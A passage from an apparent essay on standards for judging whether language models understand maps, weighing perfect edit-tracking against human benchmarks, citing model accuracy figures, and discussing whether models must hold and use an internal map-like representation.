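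A stricter standard requires a model's answers to reflect every relevant change in the map. Zhang and colleagues argue for this standard for legends, and Kawakatsu and colleagues' definition of understanding leads to similar tests.

But people rely on conventions too, and few would pass a test that required perfect tracking. One of the students Sun and colleagues tested scored 13 points lower when the colours were shuffled, but nobody would conclude that this student can't read maps. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Requiring perfect tracking from models would be an example.

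The objection is strongest where people share the bias, as with dark colours. It is much weaker for the contour plots, where the two human readers made no mistakes on the conflict items. A fairer standard would compare models with ordinary readers on the same conflict items, but most of the tests in the table don't have those human scores. Even with human scores, a finite set of edits can reveal a shortcut but can't rule out others, because an untested edit might expose one.

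On the third view, a model understands a map if it has an internal representation of the layout, with each region in its place and its value attached, and uses it to answer. This is close to the idea of competence, and it would explain why a model could answer new questions about the same map. Sun and colleagues' results give some indirect reason to doubt that three open models have such a representation. Giving the models a list of region centres and neighbours lowered their overall accuracy from 64.0% to 57.9% when they had to get the values from the colours. When the values were also in the text, the same list raised accuracy from 67.6% to 68.9%. Sun and colleagues infer that the models have trouble combining places from one source with values from another, though a long list may also just distract them.

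The main problem with this view is that a model can contain a representation it doesn't use. This may have happened in the models that misreported coordinates even though decoders found them inside the model. Patching can test whether a model uses a representation, but only in open models.

It may also be wrong to require a model to have a map-like internal layout. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mechanisms that are sufficient for a visual task from those that are necessary. A model might answer questions about neighbours from a list of borders, without any internal picture of the map. If its answers changed correctly with every edit that people can follow, denying that it understood the map would mean judging it by its resemblance to us. Conversely, a model with a perfect internal layout would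 be of little use if it still answered with the nearest number.
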